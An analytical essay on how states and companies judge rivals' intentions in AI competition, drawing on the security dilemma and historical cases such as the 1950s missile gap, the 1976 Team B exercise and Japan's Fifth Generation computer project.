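# How judgements about rival AI developers' intentions drive the acquisition of AI capabilities

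## How a state or company judges what a rival intends

In early 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build artificial intelligence (AI) into various military systems because, he said, military AI "is going to be a race" and "therefore speed wins". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI systems not doing what people want.

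The rival in this race is China, and the order rests on a threat assessment. A threat assessment is a judgement of what a rival can do and intends to do, which a government or company uses to guide its own decisions. These assessments often support acquisition, which means building, buying or adopting an AI system or the means to make one. They also support denial, which means keeping a capability from the rival, for example by export controls or blocked accounts.

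Whether a threat assessment was right is a separate question from whether it caused the acquisition or only justified something that officials or executives already wanted. Arbel and Tokson give a reason to ask the second question. American technology lobbyists have cited the race with China in arguing for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and they would have commercial reasons to want that moratorium even if China had no AI industry.

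### Capability and intention

Capability is what a rival is able to do, and outsiders can observe a good part of it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's explanation that armed forces live in identifiable garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and are too large to hide well.

Intention is what a rival plans or would choose to do. Observers have to infer it, and it often depends on circumstances. Yarhi-Milo separates expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power, from opportunistic ones, which would welcome a gain but hold back when it seems to require large sacrifices. Both kinds of state may have identical weapons. Intention can also change after an observer has judged it correctly, because leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own future decisions, as the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978)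 argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. According to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy mainly needed to know during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and he could not learn this by counting the missiles on the island.

AI makes even a rival's capabilities harder to judge. Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that analysts can count ships and ballistic missiles but not AI systems, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a tank. A bank and an army may use the same model. Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Kot argues that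 this depends on the country as well as the technology. Where private firms are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industry are closely linked, a foreign government has less reason to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian.

Kot traces US export controls on China since the 1990s and finds that Washington moved from refusing military buyers to restricting advanced technology for the whole country as military and civilian buyers became harder to tell apart. Kot concedes that this is a single case. It also concerns denying technology to a rival, so it is better evidence of how suspicion grows than of what suspicion leads governments to buy.

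### The usual evidence and its typical errors

Doctrine, an armed force's or state's settled ideas about how it will fight or compete, is attractive evidence of intentions because it deals with the future. The typical error is to mistake one author's view for state policy. Scharre mentions Chinese scholars who have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat outruns human decisions, and American scholars who use "hyperwar" for a similar idea. An analyst in Washington would easily see that a counterpart in Beijing was wrong to read the hyperwar literature as US policy, but would find it harder to notice making the same mistake about Chinese texts. An analyst therefore needs to know who wrote a text, for which readers, and whether orders, budgets or training followed from it.

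Another problem is that leaders can easily make statements they do not intend to act on. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that did not intend to keep humans in control might also agree to this. Bessent was also describing what he considered a major achievement of his own president's trip. The statement is evidence that both governments see some value in the commitment, but it is weak evidence of what either will deploy.

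Budgets are better evidence of a rival's intentions, but a budget request does not show what a state will actually buy. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* describes a fiscal 2027 request of $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance Program, which is meant to speed attack drones to combat units, and a further request of roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems. A foreign analyst would be wrong to treat the total as American spending on AI weapons, because both sums are requests and the first includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems and $13.5 billion for logistics.

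Governments can also issue orders without funding them. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) observes that in June 2026 the White House directed every national security agency to adopt AI faster, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey discloses that his company sells such software to the military.

Deployed forces are the hardest evidence to fake, but analysts who use them to predict when a rival will go to war can reach very different dates. Yarhi-Milo reports two British estimates from 1938. In April, the Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. In November, the military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939, when he thought the German army would reach its peak. War began in September 1939, about when the attaché had expected and more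 than two years before the Chiefs of Staff thought Germany would be ready.

The last kind of evidence is an operation that investigators attribute to a rival. Attribution is the claim that a particular actor carried out an act, wrote a text or trained a model in a certain way. The claim may be wrong, and even a correct one does not establish the actor's purpose. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese campaigns that penetrated American communications networks, water systems and power grids. Access to a power grid is useful for spying, wartime sabotage and deterring a war. With automation, it is also possible that nobody decided on the act. Just Security cites research in which national security experts were less forgiving of an AI-directed system's error than of a human one, partly because they wanted to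 punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine.

Mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as one does oneself, can distort the reading of all this material. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, once asked what the United States would do if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to decide faster, even if badly. It is reasonable to prepare for that, but a planner who already believes that speed wins will readily assume that Beijing does too, and may mistake his own reasoning for evidence about China. Rivals sometimes do think alike, but only evidence from the rival's side can establish this.

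### What outsiders can see of an AI model

Outsiders can observe less about a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, than about an army. A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers seldom disclose the data in full. Computing power, or compute, leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use, but these traces do not show which model the chips were training. A rival could learn most about intent from the training objectives, meaning the behaviour that the developer chose to reward, but these usually stay inside the company. The developer may also leave its strongest model unreleased, in which case outsiders may not know that it exists.

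Once a model is released, anyone with access can set it tasks and measure how well it does them. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, testers can also retrain it, remove its safeguards and try it under conditions that the developer did not choose. These tests measure capability but give only hints about how the model was trained. Arbel and Tokson note that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. This suggests that V3's training data included text from OpenAI's models. It does not show whether DeepSeek gathered the text on purpose, which would be distillation (training one model on another's outputs), or picked it up from web pages that already contained ChatGPT's answers.

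Sometimes competitors learn from a release only that something can be done, but that may be enough to make them pursue it. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Meta then reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. On this account, none of the three companies needed to judge what the others intended, because a demonstrated capability gave them enough reason to build.

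Estimates of who leads can be wrong for the same reason. US experts put China perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Anyone outside the laboratories has to base such a figure largely on models they can test, so it would be wrong if a laboratory held back its best work.

### Leaders and intelligence agencies read different evidence

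Leaders and intelligence agencies in the same government may disagree about what counts as evidence of a rival's intentions. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. She found that leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions, especially from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from the adversary's military inventory.

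Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's private assurances until Hitler broke them by invading Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet aims. Other officials hardly changed their views. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, discounted even Gorbachev's costly signals, which are actions that an insincere leader would have had strong reason to avoid. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still regarded the Soviets as merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan.

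The agencies' habit was also flawed, because American estimates of Soviet forces relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions. Analysts then inferred those intentions from the estimated forces, without always noticing the circular reasoning. Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which group was right, so her work does not show that analysts deserve more trust than presidents. It does give a reason to ask what kind of observer made a claim about a rival's AI plans. Agencies that prefer to judge by what they can count will find little in AI that they can count well, while a president returning from a summit will have a fresh impression of the other leader to draw on.

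### The security dilemma

The rival is also observing the state or company that is judging it. Jervis gave the standard account of what follows, which is called the security dilemma. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, and they respond. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own fleet put Germany's colonies and trade at risk, whatever Britain intended.

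Jervis describes the choice between cooperating and defecting with two games. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter does best if all cooperate, and deserts only for fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, and in a single round defecting pays whatever the other does. Better knowledge of each other's intentions could therefore stop the build-up between two AI powers if they are in a Stag Hunt, but not if they are in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

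Scharre, a researcher on military technology, argues that military AI competition is a security dilemma, not an arms race. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who limited the term "arms race" to abnormal growth in two or more countries' military spending caused by rivalry. Wallace counted growth above 10 percent a year as abnormal, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. The US spent about $5 billion on defence AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or some 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, which is far too little to meet that definition.

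Scharre warns that each side may automate to keep pace with the other until both are worse off. He cites the precedent of poison gas in the First World War. Germany turned to chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant advantage. He also expects haste to reduce testing, and gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash and killed 19 service members. That haste came from schedules and a funding deadline, so the case does not show how much pressure a foreign rival would add.

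Scharre's spending figure for 2020 is out of date. The $53.6 billion drone request alone is more than ten times as large, though much of it would not buy AI. The Pentagon also has over 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). However, Wallace's test applies to total military spending on both sides and depends on what caused it. Part of the extra money the White House sought in 2026 was for the war with Iran, which has nothing to do with Chinese AI. The arms-race label therefore remains unproven, but the sums are no longer small enough to count against it, as they were in 2021.

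Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race helps to create one, since each country's acceleration looks to the other like aggressive intent. Officials on the other side of the argument fear what would happen if their country stopped alone. In the summer of 2026 the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to see whether it could break into protected foreign networks. One recently departed senior official said shutting Mythos off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

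### When hedging pays

Both positions can be put into one calculation. Suppose a rival will build some AI weapon with a probability of 5 percent. If it does, and one is unprepared, the loss is 100 units. Acquiring a counterpart costs 3 and cuts that loss to 20. The expected losses are:

- without acquiring: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- acquiring, if the rival does not react: 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 4
- acquiring, if this raises the rival's probability to 30 percent: 3 + 0.30 × 20 = 9

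If the rival does not react, acquiring is the better choice, even though the rival will probably never build the weapon. A government can therefore sensibly buy against a threat it thinks unlikely, and the purchase is not a mistake merely because the threat never appears. If the purchase itself raises the chance that the rival builds the weapon to 30 percent, not acquiring is better, since the break-even point is 10 percent.

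The size of a possible loss matters as much as how likely it is. Jervis recalls that opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could therefore have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed on Moscow's intentions.

Leaving out the rival's reaction is an old habit. A 1903 British army memorandum on a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. As Jervis notes, it omitted the case in which neither built. Formal race models let both sides choose, but they still require the estimate missing from the memorandum, which is how likely the rival is to build if one holds back and how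 much more likely if one does not.

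## Three earlier assessments whose accuracy is now known

Outsiders cannot yet check most claims about what an AI rival intends, but they can check some older American assessments against archives or outcomes. In the late 1950s, many officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1976, an outside panel concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. In the early 1980s, computer scientists and members of Congress feared that Japan was about to take over advanced computing. People used each belief to argue for new spending, so one can also ask whether the belief caused the spending.

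### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two artificial satellites. US intelligence agencies responded in December with a special estimate, in which they judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and suspected a crash effort. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that is now public, dates the "missile gap" controversy from this estimate. The gap was the difference between the missile force the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have and the smaller one the United States planned to build. Some writers now compare fears about Chinese AI to the missile gap.

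The agencies quickly raised their forecasts of the Soviet missile force. According to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*, they first predicted up to ten prototype missiles by mid-1959, but in August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The CIA (1959) also gave the figure of 500 in a chronology of the estimates, and considered 1962 the more likely year. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by announcing in February 1959 that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs. He could have said this whether or not it was true, but in June two CIA analysts accepted it as fact.

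The first correction came from counting Soviet missile tests. An advisory panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August 1959 there had been only 15. A crash programme would have involved faster testing, so the panel called the Soviet pace "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea that the Soviet Union was running one. They also began to estimate launchers instead of missiles, because a missile is of little use without a launcher. The table compares their figures for mid-1961 with the number that CIA analysts later established.

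| When the agencies agreed the estimate | Soviet launchers in mid-1961, joint view | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for that month) | dissented, expecting faster growth |
| Actual number | 4 | |

The forecast of February 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. It was also too high for later years, though by a smaller factor. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, compared with the 350 to 450 in the joint forecast and the 640 in the Air Force's.

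The agencies differed partly because they had little they could count. Analysts reached the low end of the range by assuming that one factory was making the missiles, and the high end by assuming two. Their choice depended on what each agency thought Moscow wanted. In the *National Intelligence Estimate*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, Army and Navy intelligence expected about 140 launchers. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Joint Staff expected nearer 200, because they believed Soviet planners would find the military advantage worth the additional effort. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, went further and argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and would not settle for deterring an attack. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, told his director in February 1960 that the agencies could not agree because they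 viewed the Soviet goal differently.

Each service also had an interest in its own estimate. The Air Force operated American bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet missile force strengthened its case for more of them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter found 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and judged that these served the short-term interests of the individual services. They were writing for the CIA, the Air Force's main opponent in the dispute, but their comment applies to low figures as well as high ones. The Army and Navy had forecast 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA director 400 and the Air Force 700.

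Congress distrusted the shift from estimating Soviet capability to estimating Soviet intentions. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, replied that he had better evidence as well as a new method. The lower figures were closer to the truth, but Johnson's suspicion was reasonable, because the senators could not verify the figures and an administration that wanted to limit spending had reason to prefer them.

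Analysts also disagreed about how to interpret the absence of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the others. This was possible, because U-2 spy planes had still not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor instead asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles. They worked out that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, an effort that should have left traces. In this case, reasoning from American practice brought analysts closer to the truth, because it concerned labour and concrete more than political aims.

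In the 1960 estimate, also in the U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate* papers, the agencies conceded that an exhaustive review had found no operational unit or launch site beyond the test range. They still assumed that series production was under way, because so much time had passed since the first tests and most of the tests had succeeded.

New evidence arrived within about a year. Soviet forces ended the U-2 flights by shooting one down on 1 May 1960, but in August an American Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. By July better photographs had revealed two ICBM complexes, and in September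 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The evidence also showed why there were so few. The SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, was a good space rocket but an impractical weapon, because its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed extensive support facilities. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful and wait for a better missile. Analysts had correctly inferred many capabilities from the tests, but the agencies wrongly assumed that a state that kept testing a missile meant to deploy it widely.

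By September 1961 the United States had enlarged its missile programmes. John F. Kennedy had criticised the gap as a senator, and in his first months as president he sped up construction of the Polaris missile submarines and asked Congress for money to double production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. He did not reverse either decision when the estimate fell. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in the uproar over Sputnik, partly to keep the armed services from pursuing every new technology themselves. The agency was later renamed DARPA, and it used a different foreign rival to win money for AI.

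The missile gap cannot explain why the United States wanted long-range missiles, since it had begun Polaris and Atlas, its first ICBM, before Sputnik. The gap could explain only how many missiles the country built and how fast. Even for that, the CIA has denied that it was mainly responsible. Its *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public comparison of American plans with forecasts of Soviet forces. The agency was defending its own record, and the argument is slightly odd because its estimates supplied one side of that comparison. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous".

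A writer for the military history website Weapons and Warfare says the armed services exploited the alarm to increase the Pentagon's budget. The writer also says Eisenhower knew from U-2 photographs that Khrushchev was lying, but the U-2 had not covered enough territory for him to be certain. The charge against the services is more plausible, because it fits the pattern of the dissents. The assessment seems to have sped up and enlarged programmes that powerful people already wanted.

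### Team B, 1976

By the mid-1970s critics had the opposite complaint, that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted outside experts to produce a competing assessment from the same secret data. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, refused. *Team B*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes his doubt that an ad hoc group could do a more thorough job than the intelligence agencies. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the exercise in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet strategic objectives, which is what people usually mean by "Team B".

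Team B objected mainly to the way the CIA reasoned. The agency's analysts concentrated on weapons they could count and, in the panel's view, assumed that Soviet aims were like American ones. Many American strategists accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. They saw little use for forces beyond what this required. Analysts who held this view would tend to see a growing Soviet arsenal as a precaution. The panel began instead with what Soviet leaders and officers wrote for one another. It found a doctrine that even nuclear war could serve political ends and that the better-prepared side could win. It then read the separate Soviet programmes for missiles, air defence and civil defence as parts of a single plan to become that side.

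The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction to extracts from the report, credits the panel with exposing several faults in the CIA's work, including mirror imaging, neglect of Soviet culture and politics, and a habit of considering each weapons programme in isolation. These are real dangers, and Yarhi-Milo's finding that intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from military inventories gives the complaint some support. Yet an analyst who avoids mirror imaging still has to show that doctrine governs what the state will do. Officers write about how to win because that is their job if war comes, and their manuals may reveal little about whether political leaders would start a war.

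In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, Pipes recalled US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's reply to a question about winning a nuclear war. Weinberger said that anyone in his post who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Pipes took this as a sign that Washington had abandoned mutual assured destruction and moved closer to Team B's position. Weinberger's reply also shows that a government can prepare to prevail in a nuclear war without wanting one, which weakens the inference from Soviet doctrine to aggressive Soviet aims.

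The panel's treatment of submarines shows how people with a firm view of a rival's intentions can explain away a lack of evidence. American missile submarines are hard to attack because they are hard to find, and navies usually find submarines by sound. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on research into other methods, but American intelligence had found no working system. The panel's report, released by the CIA as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), treated this absence as puzzling given the Soviet effort and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed a system that American analysts had failed to recognise.

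A simple calculation shows the error. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the system exists, and that a real one would escape detection 60 percent of the time. If no system exists, they will find nothing. The chance that it exists, once they have looked and found nothing, is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5 percent

Finding nothing should therefore have lowered their estimate, or left it at 50 percent if the system was certain to remain hidden. It could not have justified raising the estimate. The Air Force could better explain its missing launch sites in 1960, because it could point to specific regions that no aircraft had photographed. No published record shows a Soviet system that could reliably track American missile submarines.

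Team B's numerical forecasts are easier to check. According to a critic quoted in *Team B*, the panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235. The panel also thought the Soviet economy was large, expanding and able to support rapid military growth. The same critic cites a 1989 CIA review which found that the agency had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. If this is right, the CIA's figures were already too high when the panel wanted to raise them. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet military policy, later compared the declassified report with the record and concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong.

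Garthoff's verdict is too sweeping if it includes the panel's view of Soviet thinking. Nonproarchive's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023) summarises an official estimate in which the agencies agreed that Moscow had not accepted mutual assured destruction, did not seek a lasting balance with the West, and wanted steadily greater power and influence. This is the best part of the defenders' case. The panel was right that any CIA analyst who assumed Soviet generals thought about nuclear war as American strategists did was mistaken. But the same agencies held that the Soviets saw military power as a way to reach their goals without war. Accepting that Soviet ambitions were extensive does not require accepting the bomber forecast or the undetected submarine system.

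Officials saw some of this. A CIA drafter asked in *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) whether to treat the B Team's report as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* endorsed outside review in principle and found some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But the board and the director had set up the exercise so that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The exercise was meant to correct a bias, but no one on the panel could correct for the opposite bias. The panel also spent much of its time attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to parts of the new one, as it had agreed to do. Someone then leaked the dispute to the press in what the committee called a garbled and one-sided form.

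It is hard to trace any particular weapon to Team B. According to Roland and Shiman, inflation-adjusted American defence spending fell in 1977, the year after the report, to its lowest level since 1951, and its recovery began with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. President Carter recommended an extra $26.4 billion for the fiscal 1982 defence budget before he left office, and President Reagan added another $32.6 billion. The panel may have influenced this build-up indirectly, since Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981. But the invasion, which everyone could see, is a simpler explanation for the change than a secret report written three years earlier.

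### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

Japan, a US ally, publicly announced a national project to develop a new generation of computers. *Introduction to the fifth generation* recounts that the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference in October 1981 to announce it, alongside projects in supercomputing and robotics. Engineers counted four earlier generations, beginning with vacuum tubes and transistors. The fifth would run many processors in parallel and use logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. MITI hoped the new computers would support AI, including machines that could converse and translate.

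The ten-year project began in 1982. Early accounts put its budget at about $850 million, on the expectation that Japanese companies would match the government's money. In the end the government spent a little over 50 billion yen, roughly $400 million at early-1990s exchange rates.

In their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project to Americans as an emergency, warning that Japan was about to dominate AI, a technology Americans had invented. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could lead a response to Japan. He knew the subject as well as anyone, but DARPA had long funded his research, and he had helped to found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two AI companies that later won contracts under DARPA's new programme.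 Some colleagues called him "chicken little". Congress took him seriously, partly because Japanese companies had already taken markets from American makers of cars, televisions and memory chips.

DARPA's 1983 plan for its new programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, covered computer chips, parallel computers and AI software. These were meant to make three military systems possible: an autonomous land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a battle-management system for naval commanders. The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would require software that applied about 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems applied 50 to 100.

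DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not share Feigenbaum's alarm. He and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, went to Japan and came back believing that the Japanese were far behind in AI and were taking the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, and he said he used it "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also claimed to have made the trip to collect material for the argument.

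#### Did fear of Japan cause the programmes?

Cooper's confession suggests that DARPA used Japan only to sell a plan it already had, and the chronology largely supports this. Kahn had wanted a large increase in funding for computing since taking over the office in 1979. He thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready to advance and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers idle. His suggestion reached Cooper in the autumn of 1981, and Roland and Shiman consider it a coincidence that MITI was announcing its project at the same time.

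The successive drafts of the plan are stronger evidence. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and justified the spending by citing competition with Japan. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the foreign threat in the proposal, but the technical core was still chips, computer design and AI. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's final plan, opens by giving critical problems in defence and the opportunity to exploit recent advances as the reasons for the programme. Because what officials wanted to buy stayed much the same when the rival changed, the rival probably did not determine what they wanted.

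Concern about the Japanese project may still have determined how much money the programme got. Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer, was genuinely worried about the project. So was Michael Dertouzos, who ran a large computing laboratory at MIT and began writing to company presidents about it. When Cooper requested $50 million for the first year, Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told him to spend substantially more. Roland and Shiman conclude that Japanese competition was the most effective argument for the programme in Congress. But Cooper made his request during the largest peacetime increase in defence spending in American history, and he had also promised the armed services useful machines, so a smaller version might well have passed without that argument.

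The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) can more plausibly be called a response to Japan. William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders together early in 1982, within months of MITI's announcement and partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They agreed to form a company in which competitors would share research on software, chip packaging, computer design and computer-aided manufacturing. Nineteen firms had joined when it opened in September 1983. One historian believes IBM and AT&T stayed out because the Justice Department had recently investigated both for antitrust violations.

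Even in this case, the Fifth Generation project was only one cause of the American response. Japan had overtaken American chipmakers in memory chips within a decade, and the Pentagon had begun a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before MITI's conference. MCC's founders were therefore responding to lost sales as well as to a plan for intelligent machines. The lost sales were evidence of what Japan could already do, so responding to them required no judgement of Japanese intentions.

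The British government sent a mission of academics, officials and business people to Japan in October 1981, where they attended the conference and explored working with the Japanese. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then recommended a national research programme. The government backed it in 1983 with about £200 million, and industry was to add £150 million. *Project START* states the usual view that MCC, the Alvey Programme and a European programme called ESPRIT were all responses to Japan's challenge. This is likely for Alvey, because the committee's work followed the mission so closely, but timing is weak evidence of cause. British researchers had their own reasons to welcome the money, since the government had cut AI research sharply in the 1970s. Ministers were also trying to keep the country's main computer maker, ICL, in business.

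Some researchers openly acknowledged the benefit of having such a rival. An unnamed American writer remarked in a 1980s paper, now in the archive of the Nautilus Institute (2012), that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing the world's attention to advanced computing. Researchers could hold this view without believing Japan would succeed.

#### What each programme achieved

The Japanese project produced working parallel computers and influenced research on logic programming, but it failed commercially. Ordinary computers improved so fast that specialised machines had little advantage, and customers had few uses for the software written for those machines.

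DARPA spent an additional $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993 and did not achieve machine intelligence either. It cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Speech recognition and language processing software met or exceeded its ambitious targets, but computer vision disappointed, as did expert systems, which applied rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. The navy received two planning systems that worked. Supporters say that DART, a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War, repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the initiative, a claim Roland and Shiman report but do not test. Parallel computing did better, and the initiative gradually became a programme for high-performance computers. Roland and Shiman's overall verdict is mixed. They are not wholly detached, because DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its support.

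They also find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. It is unclear how much the initiative contributed, because American companies outside it were also advancing rapidly, and some of its own supporters thought that Japan had chosen the wrong path before the United States reacted.

MCC spent about $300 million in its first eight years while companies joined and left. It is best known for Cyc, a long attempt to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use. Cyc became a separate company in the 1990s, and MCC's members voted to close MCC in 2000. Alvey revived British AI research and got universities and companies used to working together, but it did not protect the industry as intended. In 1990, the year the programme ended, the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of ICL.

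### What corrected each error, and how long it took

Satellite photographs did the most to correct the belief in a missile gap. The reduction of September 1961 came three years and nine months after the special estimate of December 1957, but only 13 months after the first usable satellite film. The photographs worked quickly because the dispute had come down to how many large objects there were at fixed sites. Penkovsky's report helped convince analysts that photographs showing no missiles meant there were none. The Air Force still dissented, arguing that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap and that newer missiles would follow much faster than the other agencies expected.

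Team B's claim about what Soviet leaders wanted could not be checked against photographs, but its predictions that gave a number and a date could be checked once the date arrived. By 1984, a count of Soviet bombers was enough to show that the panel had forecast more than double the actual number. That took about eight years, and the CIA's review of its own overestimates took 13. Scholars had to wait until the 1990s for the declassified report and for better access to former Soviet officials. The defenders' claims about Soviet ambition have not been disproved because they set no date by which anything had to happen.

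The public learned that Japan's Fifth Generation project would not overtake American computing when it ended in 1992, after ten years. Cooper and Kahn had learned much the same from experts who inspected the project before Congress approved their money in December 1983. MITI had published its plans and invited foreigners to discuss them, so a competent visitor could judge the technical approach without secret intelligence. Cooper left that judgement out of his pitch because correcting the belief that Japan would overtake America would have weakened his best argument for the budget.

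## How Beijing reads American AI and chip policy

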